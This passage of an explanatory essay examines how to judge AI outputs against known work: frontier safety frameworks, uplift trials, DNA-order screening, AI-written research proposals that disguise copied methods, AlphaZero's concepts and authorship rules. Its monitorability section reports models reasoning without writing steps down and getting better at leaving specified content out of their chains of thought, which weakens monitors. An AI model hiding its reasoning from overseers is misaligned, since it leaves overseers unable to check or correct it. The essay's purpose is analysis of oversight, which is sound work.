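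A harder problem is that the steps begin with a named threat. If nobody has thought of the threat, the assessor has no existing risk to measure and no defences to list. The resulting lack of an estimate is easy to mistake for an estimate of zero risk. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not account for "unknown unknowns".

### The "net new" criterion

Developers have built the same comparison into their safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which capabilities the company tests for before it releases a model. A capability belongs in the main group only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, either immediate or impossible to remedy, and "net new". A risk is net new if nobody could cause the outcome without advanced AI, using existing tools and resources such as those available in 2021. OpenAI says a similar document from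 Meta helped inform these criteria.

The fixed date is a good idea, because a baseline that includes last year's models rises every year. Suppose each new model multiplies a novice's chance of success at some task by 1.2. If the chance was 10 per cent in 2021, the first model raises it to 12 per cent and the fifth to 24.9 per cent. Each model looks like a small step compared with its predecessor, but the fifth makes success about two and a half times as likely as it was in 2021.

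The criterion also refers to the scale of the outcome, who the attacker is and what it costs, so it takes account of the effort of searching. For example, mathematicians had the papers behind the unit distance proof for years without finding the proof. An outcome that a government laboratory could achieve may still be net new for one person with a small budget.

But the baseline can still change. If another developer releases a model with comparable dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm that the release has happened and judge that relaxing them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This is partly reasonable, because safeguards on one model prevent less harm when a comparable model with weaker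 safeguards is available. But one release with weak safeguards can then change how much added risk every other developer considers acceptable.

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it meaningfully helps novices create known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without people. So OpenAI doesn't assume that models can only reproduce known threats, but its framework covers new ones only at the higher threshold.

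OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. Its lowest tier for weapons includes models that offer "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines". One example is a model that gathers public information "within distinct domains". That restriction matters because the unit distance proof combined public ideas from different fields, and the published clues in the phage case were spread over several papers.

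California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act also uses a baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than an AI model of this kind. This rule is sensible for a single fact, but it's less clear how it applies to a plan that combines public facts in a way that is not itself public.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI companies' safety documents in detail, objects to the whole approach because it covers only specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. A company does need to measure something, and a rule against unnamed dangers would be hard to follow. But Mowshowitz seems right about what is missing, because OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible and measurable, and people find it hard to call a route plausible if they have never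 thought of it.

The framework may soon change, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising it after Astra came close to the critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still applying the thresholds in November, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities.

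### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial measures how much a language model adds to what people can already do with the internet. The organisers recruit people of similar skill and randomly assign them to two groups. One group may use only the internet, and the other may also use a language model. Everyone gets the same tasks and the same amount of time. The organisers choose the main result in advance so that they can't pick a flattering one afterwards. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates.

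*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest trial of novices in a physical laboratory. Access to language models did not raise the share of novices who completed the main sequence of tasks. But few novices in either group completed it, so the trial could reveal little about small or moderate effects. Exploratory analysis suggested that the models made it easier to start tasks and helped novices get further through the protocols.

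Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because much laboratory skill is physical. Keeping cells free of contamination, or telling by eye whether they are healthy, is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions. The participants may also have needed more practice with the models, and the organisers suggest that future trials could train people to use them.

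Other trials test novices at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a trial in which ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy worked on written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks, typically one each. Computer trials need less equipment than laboratory trials and can cover more subjects. But someone can answer a question about laboratory work correctly and still ruin the experiment, so results from the two kinds of trial aren't interchangeable. The laboratory trial's organisers similarly complain that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, and that other people then treat a model's score as a prediction of how much it would help a novice.

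Trials also take so long that the models change before anyone publishes the results. The laboratory trial measured models from mid-2025, so its null result is weak evidence about a model that OpenAI placed over the High threshold in November 2026.

Uplift is hard to measure even when everything goes well. Suppose 10 per cent of novices succeed at a task with the internet, and 12 per cent succeed when they also have the model. The uplift is only two percentage points, and about ten of every 12 people who succeed with the model would have succeeded without it. But the model still increases the number of successes by a fifth, which would mean 20 more if 1,000 people tried.

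With 100 people in each group, chance alone often produces a gap of four points in either direction, so the organisers would learn very little about a gap of two. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap at the usual level of statistical significance, they would need about 3,800 people in each group, and no laboratory is likely to train 7,600 novices. A finding of "no significant uplift" therefore does not rule out an uplift that matters, particularly when success is rare in both groups.

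### Routes that nobody listed

The example assumes that the organisers can recognise success. In a trial about something dangerous, they can't let participants produce the dangerous thing, so they test harmless stand-ins for the steps that lead to it. Whoever chooses those steps naturally picks them from routes that people have taken or at least thought of.

Suppose the model also suggests a different way to reach the same result, and another five people in every hundred would succeed that way. The true success rate with the model is then 17 per cent, and the true uplift is seven points. Scoring based on the known route would still give 12 per cent and two points, because those five people didn't complete the listed steps. If none of the tasks gives participants a reason to try the other way, the organisers won't even see five unexplained failures. Adding more participants would make the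 two-point estimate more precise, but it would still be about five points too low.

In a harmless field, scoring the final result instead of the steps would solve this. For example, a proof checker gives a valid proof full marks even if nobody expected its method. But a responsible tester can't use that kind of evaluator for weapons.

OpenAI tests whether a model can help with five stages of making a biological weapon, from the initial idea to release. Experts in the field developed the tests, which cover topics such as troubleshooting laboratory processes. The first stage leaves some room for new ideas, but an expert who writes a question with a fixed answer must already know the answer. OpenAI allows for measurement error by treating any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. This caution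 helps only with threats that already have a test.

Unlisted routes may exist. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that specialists can believe for decades that no faster method exists and be wrong. That is some reason to expect surprises in biology too, but it can't show how many there will be or how bad, since a new idea in biology also has to survive experiments.

OpenAI has begun to test for novelty directly. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) collects the new tests from the safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra. In one, EUREKA-Bench, the model has to develop new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. The test measures how accurately each method predicts results the model hasn't seen, and separately grades the method's novelty. OpenAI uses the test because it thinks scientific creativity might open up dangerous lines of research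 that are "hard to anticipate".

Another test, Bio-Probe, uses 21 experimental results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026 and had not published. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. Because the results were unpublished, the model could not have looked them up or remembered them. A third test simulates several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for concerning uplift on this test.

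The company also invited two leading pandemic experts to test whether the model would come up with new threats. They used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might. They concluded that the model did badly and "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in creative or novel ways.

This offers limited reassurance. These experts treated a good new combination of known ideas as the danger and were relieved not to find one, whereas people usually say that a model only combines known ideas to suggest that there's little to fear from it. The experts were right not to be reassured just because the parts were known.

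The conclusion applies to two people using simple prompts. A test of the model alone can't establish how it would perform inside a larger system, such as the one Artiles and colleagues built to search for unlikely combinations.

### Copied ideas that the checks missed

Comparing an output with known work should be easiest when the output is a copy. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested this on research documents written by AI systems. They asked 13 experts to assume that the documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. In an earlier study by Si and colleagues, experts who were not told to suspect copying rated AI-written research proposals as more novel than human ones.

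The experts scored 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of them, on topics in language technology, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the earlier study's program. The other 14 were examples that AI researchers had published to demonstrate their systems. The scale ran from 1 for a completely original document to 5 for one whose method matches an existing method piece by piece. A score of 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier works without credit.

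Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the researchers who wrote the supposed sources. These researchers confirmed a score of 5 for seven documents and 4 for five, or 24 per cent of the total. Including the cases where the researchers couldn't be reached raises the share to 36 per cent. Only two documents got a 1. The confirmed cases included two of the four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples.

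One of those two proposed a way to measure how uncertain a language model is about its answers. Its method matched a published paper's step by step, but used different terms. For example, it called the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly items are connected, a "resonance graph". The proposal's earlier reviewers hadn't noticed the match. Mossel predicted this kind of disguised copying.

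People who look for plagiarism tend to find it, and in four cases the source papers' authors lowered the expert's score by two points or more. The confirmed figures allow for this. The experts probably also missed some sources because they had limited time. The 24 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to current models, since the system that produced most of the documents dates from 2024.

The software did much worse than the experts. The program that generated the proposals had a plagiarism filter, which searched a database of papers and used a model to compare each proposal with the closest ones. The filter rejected only about 1 per cent of proposals, and every document that later scored 5 had passed it or a similar check. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, found none of the confirmed sources, and OpenScholar, a search system with 45 million papers, found one.

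To see where the checks failed, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers, each copied from a single source. They then measured how often two models recognised the copying:

| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The copy and its source, side by side | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The copy and a search of a paper database | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The copy and the model's own memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

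The models were good at judging whether two papers matched, but the search often failed to find the right paper. Assuming a model judges a paper equally well whether it finds it or is given it, the search found the source about 58 per cent of the time for Claude and 77 per cent for GPT-4o. Turnitin and OpenScholar caught none of the 36 copies that Gupta and Pruthi tried on them. These were easy cases, because a system meant to produce original work would mix its sources.

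A comparison can miss an output's resemblance to known work, as the automatic checks nearly always did for the 12 confirmed documents. "No match" can mean that the output is new, that its source isn't in the database, or that the search covered the wrong place. An overseer who sees only the result can't tell which.

A funding agency that misses a copied idea wastes some money and denies somebody credit. A similar comparison with what is already known is also one of the checks before a biological design is made into a physical sample.

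### Comparing DNA orders with a list

Researchers usually order long pieces of DNA from companies, specifying the sequence they want. Many of these companies compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins before making it. If they find a match, they look into who the customer is and what the DNA is for.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) set common terms for this in the United States. At first it defined a "sequence of concern" as one whose best match was to an agent on the federal government's control lists, except for sequences that also occur in unregulated organisms. The exception is necessary because living things share much of their DNA, and stopping every shared sequence would delay ordinary research.

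Finding the right comparison is easier when screening DNA orders than when looking for plagiarism. The list of regulated agents is short compared with the scientific literature, and all DNA is written in the same four letters, so the software is less likely to miss a comparison because of different wording. But the list contains only recognised dangers, and resemblance is an indirect guide to what a piece of DNA does. Redesigned sequences have exposed a weakness in screening by similarity, and the makers of screening software have updated their products in response.

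### Screening by function

Screeners could instead judge a sequence by what it would do, regardless of what it resembles. The 2024 framework moved toward this. According to the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University, it asked companies to also try to screen for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they don't come from a regulated agent. The framework's definition of a sequence of concern was to include these sequences from 13 October 2026.

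That would still be a comparison with known things, although the list would be longer and better justified. A program that predicts function goes further, because it estimates what a sequence does even if nobody has studied it, and flags the sequence if the predicted function is worrying. Such a program is an evaluator, so it could work even if the recombination claim is false.

Function prediction still depends partly on resemblance. The programs learn from sequences whose effects people have measured, and they are likely to be most reliable for similar sequences. They can recognise more distant or abstract similarities than a direct comparison of letters can, but their predictions for a sequence unlike any of those measured are closer to guesses. A company would therefore want to use both methods and investigate an order if either one flagged it.

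Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, ten of which are dangerous, and a program flags nine of the dangerous orders along with 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Staff have to check about 1,009 orders. At an hour each, that is half a year's work for one person, which seems reasonable for catching nine dangerous orders. If the program instead flags 10 per cent of harmless orders, the checks take five people a full year, and about 10,000 customers with harmless orders have to wait. A rival that skips the checks can then charge less and deliver sooner, which is a good argument against leaving the decision to each company.

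US rules on screening synthetic DNA orders have moved back and forth. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces them from voluntary guidance in 2010, through industry standards that companies updated in 2017, to new guidance in 2023. An executive order then made screening a condition of federal funding. Under the 2024 framework, anyone receiving federal money for life sciences research could buy synthetic DNA, or machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the rules. The framework did not directly bind suppliers whose customers had no federal funding.

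In May 2025, another executive order directed the government to revise or replace the framework, about 17 months before the wider definition was due to take effect. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the federal office responsible for health emergencies, announces the revision and states that an update will follow once a new version is available. The 2026 history describes the way forward as uncertain. The UK government published its own voluntary screening guidance in October 2024.

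Many specialists want a firmer rule. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), an article in the biotechnology press, reports a letter of 3 June in which researchers, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. Recordkeeping has an advantage over both kinds of screening, because nobody has to recognise the danger when the order arrives. If scientists discover that a sequence is harmful a year after it was sold, a company with good records can identify the customer, who will have had the sequence all that time.

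## Judging a model by reading its reasoning and plans

A company that screens DNA orders has to judge a sequence mostly by its resemblance to known ones, because customers don't send the reasoning behind their designs. Someone overseeing a language model can often read its plan, code and chain of thought. A reader who understands a plan may notice that it's harmful even if nobody has listed that harm before. But this kind of oversight relies on outputs being *readable by experts*.

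### Who does the reading

A chain of thought can run to tens of thousands of words. A person reading 250 words a minute needs two hours to read 30,000 words. If a company's models produced 1,000 chains of that length a day, reading them all would take 250 people eight hours each.

A second model usually does most of the reading. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the typical arrangement, in which one leading model reviews another's actions and the text in which the other plans them. If the reviewing model finds something worrying, it can trigger an automatic safeguard or pass the case to a person. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well overseers can tell from this kind of evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

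Actions alone can be ambiguous. An agent deleting a file would use the same command whether it was tidying up or destroying a record. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than checking only its actions and outputs. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls reading the reasoning an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy.

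Using a second model solves the problem of volume, but the method still assumes that people can follow the text. If only the second model can follow it, the person who reviews the difficult cases has to rely on that model's assessment. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore measures what a human reader can follow, and treats the result as a lower bound on what monitors in general could follow.

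The European Union's AI Act makes a similar assumption. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people's credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much.

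These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that amendments now in force moved the date for uses like hiring and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in certain regulated products, and notes that the Commission's proposal changed the timing of these duties but not their content.

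Article 14 assumes that a suitable person can interpret a system's output correctly if the developer has designed the system well, though it doesn't require anyone to follow every step of the system's reasoning. The power to stop the system also depends on correct interpretation, as Wiener argued about off switches.

### Move 37

Games are a good test of whether experts can understand a machine's ideas, because the rules are public and the result shows who played better. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol surprised experts, and AlphaGo went on to win the game.

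Everyone watching could see where AlphaGo placed its stone, but they couldn't tell what idea was behind the move, and AlphaGo didn't explain it. Nine years later, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) said that the general concept behind the move was "yet to be understood". Someone who approves a plan line by line may likewise be able to say what each step does but not why the whole plan works.

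### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best evidence on whether people can learn new ideas from a model comes from chess. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that people didn't have, then tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters.

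AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. While the network processes a position, each layer holds a long list of numbers. One layer the team studied holds 16,384. The team represented a concept as a set of weights on such a list. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

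Suppose the list has only three numbers, which are 2, 5 and 1 after a good move and 4, 3 and 1 after a poor one. A concept that puts all its weight on the second number scores the good move 5 and the poor one 3, so it might be part of the reason for preferring the good move. The team searched for concepts of this kind in five steps:

1. They compared two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, and kept the positions where the two preferred different moves. An idea that explains the difference probably came late in training and is fairly advanced.
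2. For each position, they took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and several that it had rejected. They looked for the simplest set of weights that separated the preferred continuation from the others at every step.
3. They found other positions where the same weights separated good play from worse play, and used these as puzzles.
4. They trained an early version of AlphaZero on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. This version had to be one that rarely chose the final version's move beforehand, and the concept had to be something it could learn.
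5. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce it more accurately than patterns from human games could.

The fourth step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and the fifth removed 27.1 per cent of those left. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would remain after both steps.

The team had some independent evidence that AlphaZero's network contained chess knowledge that people lacked. In the layer with 16,384 numbers, the representations of positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent ways, compared with 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. The difference of about 5 per cent is only a rough guide to the number of extra ideas.

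All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. They first solved a set of puzzles, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts to them in words or told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
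|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The overall share of correct answers rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it somewhere else, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance justified this apparent waste of time by weakening Black's king. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. If the pawn had stayed where it was, the same sacrifice would have lost.

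Chess players have long known about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. Schut and colleagues think the novelty lay in combining such ideas in positions where nobody would expect them. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so a concept can be made of known parts even when the machine didn't get them from people. In this case, the known parts also didn't help a world champion find the move.

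The study is small, and the first grandmaster accounts for nearly half of the total improvement. Some puzzles may have been easier than others. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general, rather than the particular concepts, although players this good look for such moves anyway. The team checked for this in early versions of AlphaZero by teaching some of them with random positions, which worked much less well, but the grandmasters had no comparison group. We also can't use 8 out of 13 to estimate what share of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn, because the team first threw out concepts that a weaker program couldn't learn.

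Still, the result makes it fairly plausible that a machine's idea can be both new to the best experts in a field and teachable. But the lessons required the time of four world champions, access to the program's internal numbers, and dozens of puzzles chosen by a method that rejected nearly everything it found.

They also required an answer key, which was AlphaZero's own choice of move. That's reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero plays better than any person. If a company trained its reviewers on a model's solutions in the same way, the reviewers would get better at predicting what the model does, but that might only make them more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

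Strict reviewers have the opposite problem. Before the teaching, the grandmasters would have blocked 39 of AlphaZero's 52 moves if they had approved only the moves they would have chosen themselves. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), includes cases where a grandmaster mentioned AlphaZero's move and then played something else. An expert can easily read an idea and still reject it because it breaks the usual principles.

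### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught with puzzles partly to avoid describing the concepts. They point out that a description tends to make a concept sound familiar, because its words already stand for familiar ideas, and that a truly new concept may need a new term.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people need such terms to understand AI. One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron", a single value that OpenAI researchers found inside a network in 2017. It got that name because it rose and fell with how positive a piece of text was. The name encourages readers to assume that the network's concept is the same as theirs, whereas a made-up word would remind them that nobody has checked. New words are also convenient because they replace long descriptions. Without the word "house", for example, people would struggle to talk about houseboats.

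A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. In their demonstration, they added new words to a model and trained only the numbers for those words. One new word in a prompt controlled the length of the answer, and another made the answers more varied. Both words convey human ideas to the model. An overseer needs to learn the model's ideas instead, so they also trained a word to stand for the model's own standard of a good answer. Using this word in prompts can help reveal that standard.

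Hewitt and colleagues accept that naming a concept is different from understanding it. They also discuss the objection that existing words are enough, since people can always write a longer description, and reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. This reply seems weak for oversight, because reviewers can put up with a cumbersome description if the stakes are high, and the unit distance proof needed no new vocabulary. But the objection has a different weakness. Somebody has to understand the concept before they can describe it, and nobody has managed that for move 37.

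A more serious difficulty is that a model can use a familiar word for an unfamiliar concept. A reviewer who would ask what a strange new word in a plan means probably won't question "safe" or "finished", even if the model uses these words to mean something slightly different.

### Why models still mostly reason in human terms

People who trust the chain of thought can reasonably reply to the evidence from games that AlphaZero learned only by playing itself, whereas language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) says these models "natively process and act through human language", so one might hope that they are easier to understand than other kinds of AI.

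A standard language model also has to write out intermediate results and read them back to do a long calculation. It produces each new fragment of text by passing the earlier text through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do between fragments. Most people can likewise multiply 37 by 43 in their heads but need paper for two six-digit numbers, and what they write becomes part of the calculation.

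*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that a developer can rely on a model's written reasoning if the model can't do anything seriously dangerous without writing down the necessary thinking in a form that a monitor can read. Under that condition, the reasoning needn't be a complete or accurate account of how the model works.

Experience up to early 2026 mostly supported this view. For example, mathematicians could follow the chain of thought behind the unit distance proof. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, found that models had trouble controlling their reasoning text even when asked to, which made the text more trustworthy.

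Even AlphaZero provides some support. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports many human chess concepts in the program's network, although nothing in its training encouraged it to play like a person. If a program can arrive at human concepts just by playing the game, a model trained on human writing should share many more of them.

But a network can share many concepts with humans without sharing the important ones. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. They interpret this as a drift towards alien concepts. Another possible explanation is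 that the deeper layers drop information that is no longer needed for choosing a move.

The defence may also weaken as training methods change. After learning from human text, models go through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned in 2025 that much more reinforcement learning could make the reasoning less readable. AlphaZero is the extreme case, since it learned only from results.

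### Missing reasoning and unfamiliar reasoning

Judging a model by its reasoning can fail because the model didn't write the reasoning down or because the reader can't follow what it wrote. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* calls the relevant properties coverage and legibility. A chess program has poor coverage if it prints only its moves, and poor legibility if it explains them fully in terms no player knows.

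The evidence from late 2026 is mainly about coverage. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working, rating difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested reached only about 6 minutes.

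Suppose a plan would take the student four hours and divides neatly into parts. A model that can do six minutes' worth of that work without writing anything down needs 40 parts, so a reader of its chain of thought sees about 40 intermediate results. A model that can do 40 minutes' worth needs only six parts. Real problems don't divide this neatly, but the second model's reader would still have far fewer intermediate results to check.

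OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, found that models got better at reasoning without written steps when their initial training made them better at predicting text. Some changes to the network's design had the same effect. Developers want better prediction for its own sake, so they may unintentionally reduce how much of a model's reasoning monitors can read. Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

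They call their measures "imperfect proxies", probably in part because a model that can solve a problem without writing may still write when it's free to. In practice, however, *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, though the company hadn't intended this. OpenAI denied that the model's thinking had moved into a hidden layer. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected monitoring to keep getting harder.

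The reassuring result from March has weakened too. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still can't do this reliably over tens of thousands of words. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, says that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

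There is much less evidence that language models write down reasoning that people can't follow. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026) summarises interviews with 25 experts, who disagreed about how far models use non-human concepts and how much it would matter. The clearest examples of unfamiliar concepts still come from games. Alpöge's first version of the Riemann proof was unreadable, but it was finished code, not a chain of thought.

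Researchers and automatic monitors read so many chains of thought that they would probably have noticed by now if most were full of alien ideas. Missing reasoning is harder to notice. When a model skips a difficult step, the reader sees a short, clear text, much like one by an expert who thinks the step is obvious.

Unfamiliar reasoning can also go unnoticed because the model doesn't write it down. If a model does the hardest step without writing, nobody can tell from the text whether it used a textbook method or one as unfamiliar as AlphaGo's move 37. Models could therefore keep writing mostly in human terms while their writing covers less and less of how they reach their answers.

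Overseers could deal with unfamiliar reasoning by learning the concepts, as the grandmasters did, or by naming them. When reasoning is missing, expertise doesn't help, and overseers have to rely on the model's actions or on measurements of what happens inside it. According to Taylor, checking actions works as a minimum when a harmful action is obviously harmful, and some developers have begun to use simple internal measurements. More advanced methods aren't yet reliable enough for broad use in safety.

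The search for AlphaZero's concepts measured the model's internals and was fairly successful. But it depended on a list of continuations that AlphaZero's move search had rejected, and on a game where skill is easy to measure. Most tasks that people give to language models provide neither such a list nor an easy way to measure skill.

Developers can at least measure the decline and publish it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides monitoring into a sequence of five conditions, with an indicator for each, so that the earliest unmet condition in the sequence shows where monitoring first failed. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Under Europe's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers make that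 report to the EU's AI Office. The office could therefore learn before December 2027 that a model's written reasoning has become a poor guide to its behaviour. In that month, the first of Article 14's overseers have to start interpreting what such systems produce.

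## Rules that treat AI as a tool and a person as the author

Someone usually has to take responsibility for a model's work, whether or not they can follow its reasoning. Universities, conferences and patent offices mostly treat AI as a tool, so the author or inventor is always a person. This rule is convenient because it leaves older practice unchanged. It also resembles Samuel's view that people had put into his checkers program whatever came out of it.

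### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025 about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and other scholars met in Leiden to discuss the mechanization of mathematics. A working group of sixteen then spent eight months writing the Leiden Declaration (2026), which appeared on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and thousands of people have signed it.

The declaration asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use and to try to find the sources behind a result, since models often leave them out. Responsibility for correct arguments and complete citations "remains exclusively with the human authors". Credit also belongs to people and "should not be given to automated systems". The working group adds that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor" behind a result.

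That last statement is a mild version of the recombination claim, in the sense of *made of known parts*. A Scientific American report on the declaration was blunter: "Large language models regurgitate human ideas, often without attribution." The working group's version is true of the unit distance proof, which depended on decades of published number theory. But that doesn't mean the number theorists deserve credit for the proof. Golod and Shafarevich never applied their towers to distances in the plane, and nobody lists them as co-authors when a person uses their theorem.

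Gowers took part in the Leiden workshop but didn't sign the declaration. In July he wrote in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* that he wasn't sure what affirming "the humanity of authorship" really meant. He added that people had explained the unit distance proof very well and the model had used some highly non-trivial human mathematics, but nobody had credited the solution to a human, "and nor should it be in my view". The companion paper he co-wrote is consistent with this. In it, Alon and colleagues take responsibility for a version of the proof that they simplified and verified, but state that the result is "due to an internal model at OpenAI".

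Gowers then imagines an AI system that reads the literature, solves the problems it finds, formalizes the solutions and explains them well to anyone who asks. No person could take credit or responsibility for the results, but he doubts that this alone would make them undesirable. Theorems might end up like stars, most of which have no name. He worries more that people would stop spending years learning mathematics, leaving a vast literature that no community understands. So if one person gets a solution from a model with a single prompt, and another works out how to explain it to other mathematicians, he would give most of the credit to the second.

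This seems a better rule than the declaration's, because it rewards people for something they actually did. Its weakness, which Gowers acknowledges, is that models may soon be better at explaining too.

A more immediate problem with the declaration's rule on citations is that, as Mossel complained, users can't search the data behind a commercial model, so authors are answering for something that only the developer could check. The working group partly allows for this by asking authors to state in the paper when they can't attribute an idea satisfactorily. A September editorial in *Nature*, listed among the replies on the Leiden Declaration website, argued that AI companies must help to protect attribution.

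### How the laboratories sign their papers

On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten new results with no human author and expressed "deep respect and understanding" for people concerned about AI's effect on mathematics, including the declaration's signatories. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI put the company's name on these results, on the hundreds of manuscripts from 6 October and on three more results later that month. A spokesperson said one of the papers came from the work of "everyone at OpenAI". Anthropic lists Claude as the author. Google DeepMind still follows the traditional practice of naming human authors, and dozens of its researchers signed a paper in *Science* in October alongside academic colleagues.

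David Holmes, a mathematician at Leiden and a member of the working group, told Quanta Magazine that the author used to be the one person who had the idea, wrote the text, took responsibility for it and could answer questions. The same person would be embarrassed by a mistake, and gained or lost a reputation for mathematical skill.

Each laboratory keeps a different part of that bundle. When Claude is named, readers know where the idea came from and can even question Claude, but the name doesn't identify anyone who has to correct a mistake. OpenAI's byline identifies a company that can correct or withdraw a paper, as it did with several of the October proofs, but doesn't show whether anyone there understands the argument. Readers of Google DeepMind's papers know whom to ask, but can't tell from the dozens of names listed who or what had the idea.

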